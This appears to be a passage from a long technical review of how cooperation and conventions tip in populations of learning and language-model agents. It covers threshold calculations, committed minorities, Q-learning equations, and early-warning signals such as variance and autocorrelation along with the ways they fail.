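| Post | Random network, full response | Random network, averaged response | Network with hubs, full response | Network with hubs, averaged response |
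|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 10.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | at most 1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 21.1% | 18.5% | 13.3% | at most 1% |
| The police should be defunded | 13.5% | 11.3% | 9.9% | at most 1% |
| Right to own a gun | 5.8% | 4.5% | 4.4% | at most 1% |

Baumann and Starnini then ran full simulations on networks of 1,000 agents, querying a language model for every decision. On the random network, the lowest and highest tipping seeds among the four posts were 5.9% and 20.6%, very close to the values from the full response. On the network with hubs, they were 5.6% and 14.7%, slightly higher than calculated. The averaged response fails badly on this network because it gives every number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents have that number. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the network but contribute 94% of the average, so the calculation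 treats ordinary agents almost like hubs.

The full measured response did not always predict better than the averaged one. On the random networks, the police post spread slightly earlier than the full response implied, and its cascades were closer to the averaged response's prediction.

The content of a post can also determine whether there is a jump. On a sparser random network, with an average of two contacts per agent, cascades of the other three posts grew smoothly with the seed, but the gun post jumped to about 73% of the network from a seed of 1.6%. Each new sharer of the gun post there prompts an average of 0.79 further agents to share without other encouragement, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. At a value of 1 or more, even a tiny seed would spread through the network.

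The close agreement results partly from the experiment's design, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents have no memory and receive only the post and two numbers, so f(m, k) describes them completely. The experiment therefore shows which measurements such a calculation needs, but gives little evidence of how well the method would work for agents with richer information. The experiment also used only one model and one prompt.

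The method also doesn't always need fewer queries than simulation. It took about two million queries per post, enough to simulate 2,000 full cascades if each agent decided once per cascade. But the same measurements can then predict cascades on any network, as long as they cover the number of contacts each agent has.

### Estimating the response from running groups

Some responses are hard to measure in isolation because agents also react to the arguments in one another's messages. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the response from interacting groups. Most groups had 32 agents, who discussed a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds over a network of friendly and unfriendly ties. The fitted formula gives the probability that an agent takes one side, based on its own leaning and its contacts' latest opinions, and weights friendly and unfriendly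 contacts differently.

The formula predicted agents' next opinions with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A mean-field version, which ignores the network of friendly and unfriendly ties and assumes agents respond to the average opinion of the whole group, scored only 54% to 74%.

The fitted formula also implies a critical "social temperature", or level of randomness in agents' choices, above which groups would no longer build up strong opinions. El and colleagues place their groups below this threshold, but they varied the temperature only in the formula, not in the language models. The outcome of a particular group was only partly predictable, since four runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently.

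### How large must a committed minority be?

A population can also tip because some of its members refuse to adapt. In the worked example, if a share p of agents always cooperates, the long-run states solve

x = p + (1 − p)F(x).

On the steep curve with h = 60%, a population that starts out defecting switches to cooperation once about 33% of agents are committed cooperators. By the same calculation, cooperation ends once about 9% of agents are committed defectors. The share of committed agents needed to cause a switch is called the *critical mass*, and it depends on which behaviour is already established and which one the minority promotes.

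The differences are even larger in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). Its agents play the same word-matching game but remember only their last three interactions, so with two words there are 85 possible memories. The calculation starts with every agent's memory filled with the established word and searches for the smallest committed group that can replace that word.

In a population of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace "sadness" with "joy", but replacing "joy" with "sadness" took more than 63%. Other pairs were more balanced, with 21% needed to replace "joy" with "anger" and 29% for the reverse. The population switched from "trust" to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no committed group, however large, could switch it back. Results for the same pair of words could also be very different with another model. Moving a population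 to an intermediate word first can sometimes lower the critical mass.

An experiment with people, which Flint and colleagues cite, found a critical mass of 25%. No single number could describe the language-model populations, because a group that easily resists one rival convention may have no resistance to another. Testing a group against only one rival would therefore not show that it is stable.

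The calculated values apply to large populations, where they agree with simulations based on the stored probabilities. In small groups, the critical mass can vary considerably from run to run.

### What a social dilemma would add

The agents lost nothing by sharing a post, and both partners in the word game earn the same reward for a match, whichever word they choose. In a social dilemma, by contrast, an agent can gain at the expense of others. The threshold is usually a payoff value, such as a level of the temptation to defect, so a researcher would have to measure the response at many payoff values. With 20 values, the two million queries in the sharing experiment would become 40 million. The response may also barely change from one value to the next. Most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero, so the calculation would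 probably give no threshold in risk.

Memory multiplies the number of situations an agent can be in. Three rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner can unfold in 64 ways, and an agent that remembers three rounds with each of four neighbours could be in any of about 17 million situations. Testing all of them is impractical, so a researcher would have to find out which parts of the history the agent uses.

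Retaliation is a deeper problem because it makes a partner's next move depend on the agent's own. A mean-field calculation with random partners ignores this link. Consider an agent that cooperates if it and its partner made the same choice in the last round, and otherwise defects. Game theorists call this strategy *win-stay, lose-shift*. If a share x of the population cooperates and partners change every round, the share in the next round is

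F(x) = x² + (1 − x)².

This curve crosses the diagonal at 50% and at 100%, but only the crossing at 50% is stable, so the calculation predicts that a few mistakes will reduce cooperation from 100% to 50%. In fixed pairs, the same agents recover almost immediately. After one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, and because their choices then match, both return to cooperation. A correct measurement of the individual agent can thus lead to a wrong prediction for the population if the calculation leaves out which agents meet again. For repeated games, the equations have to track pairs of agents, or longer chains of them, instead of a single average.

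Cooperation is also reversible, unlike sharing in these simulations. An agent that has shared a post stays a sharer, so the order in which agents decide doesn't affect the final size of a cascade. But cooperators can defect in the next round, so a population may cycle without settling.

Finally, a measured response describes an agent at one moment. It remains usable while the model's weights and instructions stay fixed, as long as the measurement covers whatever the agent remembers. If training continues, the response changes, as it did for the apple-gathering agents in Perolat and colleagues' study, which learned to attack one another. A threshold calculation for such agents has to include how they learn.

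### Equations for agents that keep learning

For simple reinforcement learners, the learning rule is known, so researchers can derive the equations without measuring anything. One example is the equation for smooth Q-learning, which has a fold at a critical exploration rate. *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, by Geng, Barfuss and Chen, derives equations for networks of Q-learners. Each pair of neighbours plays a Prisoner's Dilemma in its own environment, which tends to prosper if both cooperate and to degrade if either defects.

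Following every agent separately would take too many equations, so the model's equations describe how value estimates are distributed among pairs of neighbours. They rely on a *pair approximation*, which treats the neighbours of an agent's neighbour as typical of that neighbour's contacts, whatever the first agent is like. When agents learn slowly, the equations become even simpler, because the environments settle into a stable pattern long before behaviour changes.

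For 100 agents on a grid with a learning rate of 0.001, the equations' predictions closely matched the average of ten simulations, in which all agents learned to cooperate. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raised its partner's by 5 in a prosperous environment and 1.2 in a degraded one. When the partner gained 1.2 in both environments, cooperation did not emerge. There should therefore be a threshold between 1.2 and 5 for the partner's gain in the prosperous environment, and solving the equations could locate it without simulating every value in between.

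Equations derived from a learning rule can still be inaccurate if they simplify the rule. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found such an error in widely used equations for Q-learning. The equations assume an agent updates its estimates for all actions at every step. This is a good approximation for agents that play thousands of rounds between updates, since they will usually have tried every action. But ordinary Q-learners update after every round and change only the estimate for the action they just took.

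Goll and colleagues tested two ordinary Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01. The older equations predict that both agents will settle at about 23% cooperation within a few hundred rounds. In one simulation, the agents began with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70% and soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation, which lasted for about two million rounds before breaking down. The agents eventually entered a lasting cycle in which their cooperation rose and fell in turn.

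The delay is long because cooperators rarely try defecting. Two agents that always cooperate come to value cooperation at 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15. Suppose one of them still values defection at only 3. At the exploration rate in this experiment, it defects about once in 160,000 rounds. When it does, it earns 5, which implies that defecting is worth about 17, but the learning rate is so low that its estimate rises by only 0.14. Defections slowly become more frequent, and after a little over a million rounds the estimate for defection catches up with the estimate for cooperation.

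The payoffs and settings don't change before this collapse, so it isn't caused by crossing a threshold. A parameter sweep that ended each run after 100,000 rounds would still record the pair as cooperative, and might show a false threshold between lasting cooperation and defection. The result also depends on the agents' initial estimates. The long cooperative phase did not occur when these were high, at around 25.

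Goll and colleagues corrected the equations by multiplying each update by the probability that the agent chooses that action. The old and new equations have the same rest point, at 23% cooperation. It is always stable in the old equations, but in the new ones, with an exploration rate of 1, it becomes unstable when the discount factor exceeds about 0.75, and a cycle replaces it. Finding where the curves cross is therefore not enough to predict what learning agents will do, because whether they stay at a crossing depends on how they update.

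The corrected equations also reproduce the long cooperative phase, but they predict its duration only roughly because the rare defections happen at random times. With a discount factor of 0.97, two agents that each start at 90% cooperation keep cooperating for longer than any feasible simulation could run, although the equations show that this state is also temporary.

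## What warning signs appear before cooperation collapses?

Most operators will not be able to calculate a threshold because they will have neither a measured response nor a known learning rule. They can still track how quickly a running population recovers from small disturbances. Recovery may slow well before average cooperation falls.

Population size can fail to warn of a collapse. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* compared yeast populations made up only of cooperators with populations that also contained defectors. Both kinds had settled at similar sizes. The researchers then diluted six populations of each kind 32,000-fold, instead of the usual 667-fold. All six populations of pure cooperators survived, but all six with defectors died out.

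### Why recovery slows down

Let y be a small gap between the current level of cooperation and its stable level. Close to the stable level, the pull back towards it is proportional to the gap:

dy/dt = −ry, so y shrinks as exp(−rt).

After a disturbance, 37% of it remains after a time of 1/r, where r is the recovery rate. The pull back toward the stable state is zero at both that state and the unstable state, so it is very weak between them when they are close together. As the two states meet in a fold, r falls to zero and disturbances last longer and longer, which is called critical slowing down.

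Small random disturbances also hit most populations all the time. If their strength s is constant, they add s² to the variance of y per unit of time, while recovery removes variance at a rate of 2r times its current value. The two balance when

variance = s²/(2r).

The autocorrelation from one time unit to the next is exp(−r). *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) lists both formulas among the standard early-warning signals. If r falls from 1 to 0.1, variance rises tenfold and autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An operator can therefore estimate r from ordinary records, without deliberately disturbing the population.

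*Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives the same slowing in a model of coordination, where disagreement takes longer to fade as the coupling strength approaches its limit. The paper proposes variance and autocorrelation in disagreement as indirect warnings when observers cannot measure the coupling itself.

### A late warning in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt under smooth Q-learning, cooperation vanishes when the exploration rate d passes about 0.321. Linearising the learning equation around the cooperative state gives

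r = d − 3x(1 − x),

where x is the share of cooperators. One unit of time in that equation lasts d/α updates, where α is the learning rate, so the unit itself grows with d. Someone who counts updates would measure a recovery rate of αr/d. The last three columns below use this rate, with α = 0.01 and random disturbances of constant strength per update.

| Exploration rate d | Cooperation | r | Updates until 37% of a disturbance remains | Variance (d = 0.20 is 1) | Autocorrelation over 100 updates |
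|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99% | 0.178 | 110 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 94% | 0.124 | 240 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.32 | 89% | 0.034 | 950 | 8.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.321 | 88% | 0.015 | 2,150 | 19 | 0.95 |

These signals are much clearer than the fall in cooperation, but most of their change comes very late. Variance only doubles between d = 0.20 and d = 0.30. An operator who raises d in steps of 0.05 would see this doubling at 0.30 and find cooperation gone at 0.35.

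*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) explains that near a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. The rate therefore halves only after the population has covered three-quarters of that distance. At a transcritical bifurcation, as in Chen and colleagues' model of environmental feedback, the recovery rate falls in direct proportion to the distance, which gives a steadier warning.

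Measuring the early part of the rise requires a long run at each setting. With 20 measurements per setting, taken 100 updates apart, chance could easily hide a doubling of variance or produce an apparent one. About 100 measurements would usually be enough, but they take 10,000 updates, during which d has to stay constant.

The random disturbances that make variance measurable can also end cooperation early. If the share of cooperators typically varies by half a percentage point at d = 0.20, the formula gives a variation of about 1.5 points at d = 0.32. The unstable point is then only 3 points below the cooperative state, so ordinary chance fluctuations would soon carry the population past it. At d = 0.30 the gap is 12 points, and a crossing is very unlikely. For this population, nearly all of the useful warning comes between d = 0.30 and d = 0.32.

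### One defector among cooperators

An experimenter can deliberately disturb a population and time its recovery. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues did this in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (2016), using a network of 100 simulated agents that learn only by copying. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff for each neighbour, who gains three times that amount, while a defector gives up nothing. At every step, a random agent leaves and a newcomer arrives, chooses a role model and copies its strategy. The newcomer links to the role model with probability 60%, and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q.

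Newcomers are more likely to choose agents with higher payoffs as role models. Their chance of choosing an agent is proportional to (1 + δ) raised to the power of its payoff, where δ is the strength of selection. If one agent's payoff is 10 units higher than another's, newcomers are 5% more likely to choose it under weak selection (δ = 0.005) and 2.6 times as likely under strong selection (δ = 0.1).

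The control parameter is q. A high q creates a dense network in which cooperators prosper, but it also helps defectors spread, because a newcomer that copies a successful defector connects to most of the neighbours that the defector was exploiting.

Each trial started with a network of cooperators that had already run for 1,000 steps. One defector then joined, and the trial continued until the defectors had either disappeared or taken over. Cavaliere and colleagues ran 20,000 trials at each value of q from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.02, or about a million trials for each selection strength.

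Cooperation almost always survived over a wide range of q. Above a certain value, its chance of survival dropped steeply, though Cavaliere and colleagues describe the change as continuous. The drop came at a lower q under strong selection. Under weak selection, survival first became slightly more likely as q rose, then much less likely, so improving stability did not rule out a later collapse.

Cooperation was much harder to restore than to lose. A single cooperator that joined a network of defectors had a better chance of taking over at lower q, but it was never certain to succeed. Any lone newcomer can disappear by chance, but a lone defector still took over almost every time at high q under strong selection, as Cavaliere and colleagues note in a preprint of the study. Cooperation returned reliably only when several cooperators arrived together.

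The study followed four indicators as q approached the value at which cooperation survived only half the time.

| Indicator | Definition | Change before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 1 divided by the number of steps until the last defector disappears | Falls |
| Maximum size | Largest number of defectors during the trial | Rises |
| Structural coefficient | Links between cooperators, divided by links between cooperators and defectors | Falls |
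| Average degree | Average number of links per agent | Rises |

The falling return rate resembles critical slowing down, but Cavaliere and colleagues point out that it does not prove that a bifurcation exists.

The first of two tests measured how consistently each indicator moves in one direction as q rises. It repeatedly picked the result of one random trial at each value of q and calculated *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation that is 1 for a steady rise, −1 for a steady fall and 0 for no trend. Average degree had the strongest trend at every selection strength. The other three indicators had weaker trends, which became clearer as selection grew stronger.

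The second test compared pairs of q values. It raised an alarm if an indicator changed by more than a threshold between the two, and counted the alarm as correct if cooperation was no more likely to survive at the higher value. Varying the threshold produces a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for guessing.

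All four indicators did better under strong selection than under weak selection. Under weak selection, they became accurate only when the data included values of q above 0.8, close to the collapse. The preprint describes all four as poor before that point, while the published paper describes all except average degree as moderately accurate.

Average degree did best in the first test and worst in the second, probably because it tracks q rather than the risk of collapse. As q rises, newcomers copy more links, which makes the network denser whatever happens to cooperation. Under weak selection, the network starts getting denser while the risk of collapse is still falling. A high Kendall's tau is therefore weak evidence that an indicator gives useful warnings.

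The return rate and maximum size partly measure how often cooperation has already collapsed in the trials, because the study recorded a return rate of zero and a maximum size of 100 whenever defectors took over. A fairer test of advance warning would use only the trials in which cooperation recovered.

The main trials also allow only one invasion each. In further simulations, newcomers sometimes adopted the opposite strategy by mistake, and cooperation repeatedly collapsed and returned. Most indicators still detected the rising risk.

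Cavaliere and colleagues expect such measurements to be hard in practice because an observer has to identify the defectors and follow their interactions. Software agents may be easier to study. An operator who can copy the whole state of a population could add a defector to each of many copies and measure how long each takes to recover, without risking the original population.

### Which quantity carries the warning

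Other quantities can be more informative to monitor than the share of cooperators. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2018), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, studied agents that play a snowdrift game, adopt more successful strategies and rewire their links. The control parameter is how fast agents rewire relative to how fast they change strategy. As rewiring speeds up, the population first starts to oscillate. Before the oscillations began, variance in the number of links between cooperators and defectors rose in the way theory predicts, while variance in the share of cooperators showed no clear pattern.

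A later change came with much less warning. At still higher rewiring rates, sudden outbreaks of defection interrupt long periods in which nearly everyone cooperates. The cooperative state is then a *saddle*, stable against most disturbances but not all. The population stays near it until a destabilising one occurs, and nothing in its earlier behaviour shows when that will be.

Kuehn and colleagues therefore try to detect the escape in its slow early phase. As the population leaves the saddle, the distance it covers grows exponentially, so the logarithm of that distance rises in a straight line. When the slope turns from negative to positive, the escape has begun. In the game, the slope turned positive before sharp drops in cooperation at rewiring rates of about 0.944 and 0.957. This demonstration was qualitative. They assumed that an escape would come and set no threshold for raising an alarm.

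Warning signs can also appear in individual agents before they appear in the group. *The coupling effect between the environment and strategies* (2023) describes simulated agents that mostly choose their dominant strategy and occasionally explore. Cooperation stayed high until it suddenly collapsed, with no warning in the group as a whole. But every agent's payoff difference between cooperating and defecting had been shrinking, and for up to nine agents it was below 0.3. These agents switched to defection first, around step 1,080, and the rest followed.

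An operator might have used the same measurement to anticipate the late collapse of cooperation between Goll and colleagues' two Q-learners. With access to the learners' value estimates, the operator could have watched the value of defection catch up with that of cooperation. Language-model agents do not keep a table of values, so an operator would need a substitute, perhaps regularly asking copies of an agent to choose in a standard set of situations.

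When two interacting types produce oscillations, autocorrelation may not approach 1 near a threshold, according to *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013). For example, if the population cycles once every six measurements, autocorrelation approaches 0.5. Variance should still grow without limit. But *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a large system can hide the rise in both statistics, and *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) concludes that indicators based on slowing down often fail to give reliable forecasts.

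### Forecasting the outcome of an invasion

A neural network can combine several measurements without anyone choosing an indicator by hand. In *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025) trained five types of neural network to forecast whether cooperation would recover from an invasion by defectors. Each simulated population has 100 agents in a fixed network, 10 of whom start as defectors. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. At each step, one random agent copies a neighbour's strategy, favouring neighbours that earn more. The simulation ends when all agents cooperate or all defect.

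The neural networks received five counts for each of the first 30, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 steps: cooperators, defectors, links between two cooperators, links between two defectors, and links between a cooperator and a defector. Only one agent updated per step, so each agent updated once per 100 steps on average. Yang and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each set of conditions.

| Selection | Short windows (30 to 100 steps) | Long windows (500 or 1,000 steps) |
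|---|---|---|
| Weak | High accuracy, but collapses poorly identified | Accuracy about the same |
| Strong | Accuracy around 60% | Clearly higher accuracy |

The high accuracy under weak selection is misleading because collapse is rare there. With no selection, defectors would take over in about 10% of runs, which is their initial share. A forecaster that always predicted recovery would be right about 90% of the time but miss every collapse. The neural networks had a similar bias. Under weak and medium selection, they missed many collapses, especially with short windows, and many of their predictions of collapse were wrong.

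Under strong selection, recovery and collapse are more evenly balanced, so an accuracy of 60% is only slightly better than chance. Longer windows helped, and two designs based on *long short-term memory*, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward, did best. However, strong selection makes the simulations finish sooner. Some of the invasions may have been nearly decided by step 1,000, which would make them easier to forecast but leave little time to intervene.

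Accuracy was also higher when the temptation to defect was greater, and in networks with a few highly connected agents. Part of this improvement could come from more one-sided outcomes. For example, Yang and colleagues found that collapse was less likely in the networks with highly connected agents. When collapse is rarer, always predicting recovery is more accurate.

These forecasts apply only once defectors have begun to invade a population. An operator could use them to decide whether to intervene after a few agents have started to defect, but would need another method to find out whether a population without defectors is approaching a threshold.

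### General methods from 2026

Recent work on tipping points has produced several methods that need no model of the system. Masuda's method uses variance alone. It records the variance at each value of a changing control parameter u and fits two curves to the results, a straight line and

V = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b,

which grows without limit at the threshold u_c. If the second curve fits much better three times in a row, the method raises an alarm and reports its estimate of u_c. Noise that simply grows at a steady rate should not trigger it, although it would produce a high Kendall's tau.

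Masuda tested the method on an equation with two stable states and a fold at u = 3.079. It raised an alarm before the fold in all 100 runs. In one run, the alarm came at u = 2.702 and the method estimated the fold at 3.185. The estimates varied considerably between runs, and they were far too low when the alarm came before u = 2.4. Each run used up to 50 values of u, with 100 measurements at each. That much data would be hard to collect from a population of language-model agents, and the operator would also have to know which parameter is changing.

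Spatial methods use a single snapshot of many agents instead of a long record. One warning signal is the variance between agents, but this also includes permanent differences, such as how many contacts each agent has. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) shows that the expected variance is the sum of a part due to these permanent differences and a part due to random fluctuations. Only the part due to fluctuations can grow without limit near a threshold. Other common spatial statistics, including skewness, may rise on one network and fall on another.

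A fluctuation that moves all agents by the same amount does not add to the variance between them. If a population consists of copies of one model that become less cooperative together, a snapshot could therefore fail to show the change at all, while a record of the group's average cooperation over time would show it.

*Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) removes most of the permanent differences between units by subtracting from each unit's current value the value it had when the system was far from any threshold. Suppose three agents normally cooperate 95%, 80% and 60% of the time, and later 94%, 70% and 61%. The raw variance between them hardly changes, but the changes from baseline are −1, −10 and +1 points, which makes the second agent's drop easy to see.

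Adjusted variance was tested as a warning sign on 40 networks under ten conditions, using models of epidemics, gene regulation, species that depend on one another, and coupled units with two stable states. In eight of the ten conditions, it rose increasingly steeply before the transition on at least 85% of the networks. The method still worked well with up to 80% of the units unobserved. It would need some adaptation for agents that can only cooperate or defect, because a single snapshot shows each agent's last move and not its tendency to cooperate. Averaging each agent's moves over several rounds would be one solution.

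A third approach trains a model to reproduce the system's behaviour and then analyses the model. In *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use *reservoir computing*, which trains only the output of a network whose connections are otherwise random and fixed. They train a model on each successive window of a time series, calculate each model's recovery rate, and extrapolate the trend to the point where the rate reaches zero. They tested the method on standard equations, eight real-world datasets and Atlantic Ocean circulation.

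The square-root law makes such an extension difficult near a fold. In the stag hunt, the recovery rate per update is 89% of the learning rate at d = 0.20 and 41% at d = 0.30. A straight line through these two values reaches zero at about 0.39, well beyond the true threshold of 0.321. Li, Zhu and colleagues fit curves instead, which should reduce this error if the record already includes some of the steeper decline.

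The fourth method can learn from earlier collapses. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a network called TipPFN on about a million artificial examples. TipPFN estimates how close a system is to a threshold from a short record, and can also use past episodes from the same system. Averaged over 15 datasets, the area under its ROC curve was 0.68 without past episodes and 0.86 with two of them. Predicting from the trend in variance gave 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

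Past episodes helped most where the usual theory does not apply. In a model of ocean circulation that tips because conditions change too fast, TipPFN scored 0.26 without past episodes, which is worse than guessing, and 0.91 with two. Real collapses are rare, but simulated ones may be good enough. On a dataset of water flea extinction, simulated episodes worked at least as well as observed ones. An operator of AI agents could produce such episodes by driving copies of a population to collapse.

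TipPFN has been tested in climate science, ecology, epidemics, engineering and medicine, but not on games or learning agents. The other three methods also seem untested on games or learning agents. For language-model agents, the closest evidence is the higher autocorrelation in the less stable CIVA communities, but none of these communities moved towards a threshold during a run. A direct test would slowly change the payoffs, scarcity or exploration rate in many populations of learning agents, keep conditions safe in others, and count how often each method raises an alarm early enough to act on.

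## When do the warning signs mislead?

Such a test would have to count both missed collapses and false alarms. Both are common in climate science and ecology, where researchers have used these methods for longer. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists what methods based on critical slowing down require: a stable state that loses its stability gradually, random disturbances that are small and simple, a sufficiently detailed record, and conditions that keep changing slowly in one direction.

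These conditions can hold even when the outcome jumps. In the stag hunt, cooperation ends in a jump, and recovery slows beforehand. Recovery also slows in the model in *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025), where popular choices become ever more popular, although the paper argues that the collapse comes without warning because it is discontinuous. In the paper's equations, a small deviation from an even mixture is multiplied by α(1 − β) at each step, where α is the strength of the feedback and β is the share of fresh input. Deviations therefore fade more and more slowly as this factor approaches 1, the point at which the even mixture becomes unstable.

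### Collapses without a warning

A population that still recovers quickly from small disturbances can collapse if noise carries it out of its basin of attraction. In the tipping equation of Ashwin and colleagues, with μ = 1 and λ fixed, small disturbances fade at a rate of 2. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) gives the average time before noise of strength D tips the system as about π exp(4/(3D)). This is 1.9 million time units for D = 0.1, but only 2,500 for D = 0.2. The recovery rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which system will tip sooner. Variance is twice as high in the second case, but it doesn't rise as the escape approaches.

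Boettiger and Hastings (2013) explain in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* that large chance deviations, including escapes, are rare but fast. Variance and autocorrelation rise during the deviation, which leaves little time to act. Both also rise in large deviations from which a system returns, and even in a model with only one stable state, so the rise doesn't show that a collapse is coming.

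A warning can also come too late when conditions change faster than the population can follow. Ritchie and Sieber shifted the stable state of the same equation at slightly less than the speed that would tip the system without noise. Autocorrelation had barely begun to rise when the state was moving fastest, and variance rose even later. Escapes were most likely about 1.5 time units after that moment, only three times as long as an early disturbance took to shrink to 37% of its original size. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports a similar problem in a laboratory experiment on sound waves driven by heat, where faster changes in the control parameter left less warning time.

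If an operator changes a setting quickly, a population of learners can cross the threshold before the operator has time to measure the slowdown. Suppose the operator raises the exploration rate in the stag hunt from 0.30 to 0.33 over 500 updates. The population crosses the threshold after about 350 updates, but close to the threshold a disturbance takes more than 600 updates to halve.

In a spatial population, collapse can start in one place while the rest is still stable. In the punishment model of Zhao and colleagues, a large enough patch of cooperators took over a grid of defectors. Defectors could probably take over the same way where both states are stable and defection spreads at the border between them. Small patches of defectors would shrink, so average cooperation would recover quickly until chance produced a patch large enough to grow. On a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, 500 defectors lower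 average cooperation by only 0.05 percentage points, which is easy to miss.

If agents only copy one another, there may be no warning sign to measure before the first defector arrives. Kuehn and colleagues compare this to an epidemic, in which the number of infected people stays at zero while the pathogen is absent, whatever other disturbances occur. On measles records from 60 cities in the United Kingdom, their method for detecting the early phase of an escape predicted outbreaks within the next two and a half months better than chance. However, the method only works once growth has started.

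When a sudden change causes a shift, the population does not approach it gradually. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) includes step-like shocks among the transitions for which theory predicts no slowing down. Replacing the model behind a group of agents is such a shock, and so is a sudden cut in rewards, which can end cooperation in the stag hunt. Records from before the cut could not reveal this effect, so the operator would have to try the change on a copy of the population first.

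An operator who monitors the wrong quantity can miss even a gradual approach to an abrupt shift. Near a fold, usually only one combination of a system's variables recovers slowly from disturbances, while the others recover as fast as before. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes ecological models in which the most common warning signals did not appear for this kind of reason. Something similar could happen in a population that relies on punishment, where the share of punishers can drift downwards while nearly everyone still cooperates.

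The record may also be too short to show a trend. Proverbio and colleagues simulated honey bee colonies approaching collapse as more foragers died. With 10,000 days of data, variance and autocorrelation showed significant trends after about 1,600 days. With one year of data, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled.

### Alarms without a collapse

Recovery also slows before changes that do little harm. In the environmental feedback model of Chen and colleagues, the mean-field equation implies that small disturbances to full cooperation fade at a rate of 3 − T, where T is the temptation to defect. This rate does not depend on P, the payoff for mutual defection, so recovery slows in the same way as T approaches 3 whatever the value of P. But at T = 3.1, cooperation settles at 91% if P is 0 and at 50% if P is 2. Someone who measured only recovery could not predict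 which of these declines would follow.

*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transition.

Variance can also rise because disturbances become stronger, as *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) points out. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) tested whether variance could distinguish this from an approaching threshold in six model systems. Half of the simulations approached a threshold and began to flicker between two states. The rest came no closer to a threshold, but their noise temporarily increased. For most of the systems, variance distinguished the two cases no better than guessing. A neural network trained to recognise flickering did much better, although it missed flickering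 in two records of dormouse body temperature.

Proverbio and colleagues also tested warning signals on ten real beehives, using hive temperature as a stand-in for each colony's health. Five colonies had a severe mite infestation and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
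|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The simplest signal did best, though ten hives are too few for precise estimates. The researchers chose an alarm threshold for average temperature after they knew which colonies had collapsed, which should have favoured the method. Even so, with daily data, the alarm went off in all five surviving colonies and in only three of the five that collapsed. Temperature is an imprecise measure of a colony's strength, so a direct measure might work better. An operator of software agents can count cooperative actions directly.

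### Signals that come from learning itself

Learning agents can cause further false alarms because their settings often change during training. There seem to be no experiments on this, so the following examples are inferences from the learning equations.

Many training schedules gradually lower the learning rate, which slows the population's dynamics without bringing it closer to the threshold. In the stag hunt with an exploration rate of 0.20, halving the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the autocorrelation over 100 updates from 0.41 to 0.64. Raising the exploration rate to 0.30, close to the threshold, would have almost the same effect. If the disturbances come from random variation in rewards, halving the learning rate also cuts the variance by about half. An operator could therefore take the higher autocorrelation as a warning and the lower variance as reassurance, although the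 distance to the threshold has not changed.

Changes in exploration affect variance even in games without a threshold. Suppose more exploration raises cooperation among 100 agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma from 1% to 20%. If the agents choose independently, the cooperation rate typically varies between rounds by 4 percentage points instead of 1, so its variance rises 16-fold. When exploration falls, variance shrinks, which could hide a real warning. Operators could reduce this problem by comparing each signal with simulations that follow the same exploration schedule under safe conditions.

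Agents may also react to the warning itself. Du Plessis and colleagues note that in financial systems, knowing that a transition is coming can cause damage long before it happens. In the stag hunt with an exploration rate of 0.30, about 94% of agents cooperate, and cooperation recovers from a drop only if it stays above 81.5%. If a warning led another 13% of the population to defect as a precaution, it would cause the collapse it predicted. Language-model agents might read such a warning in a shared log, so it may be safer to keep warnings where agents can't see them.

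### Judging a method by past collapses

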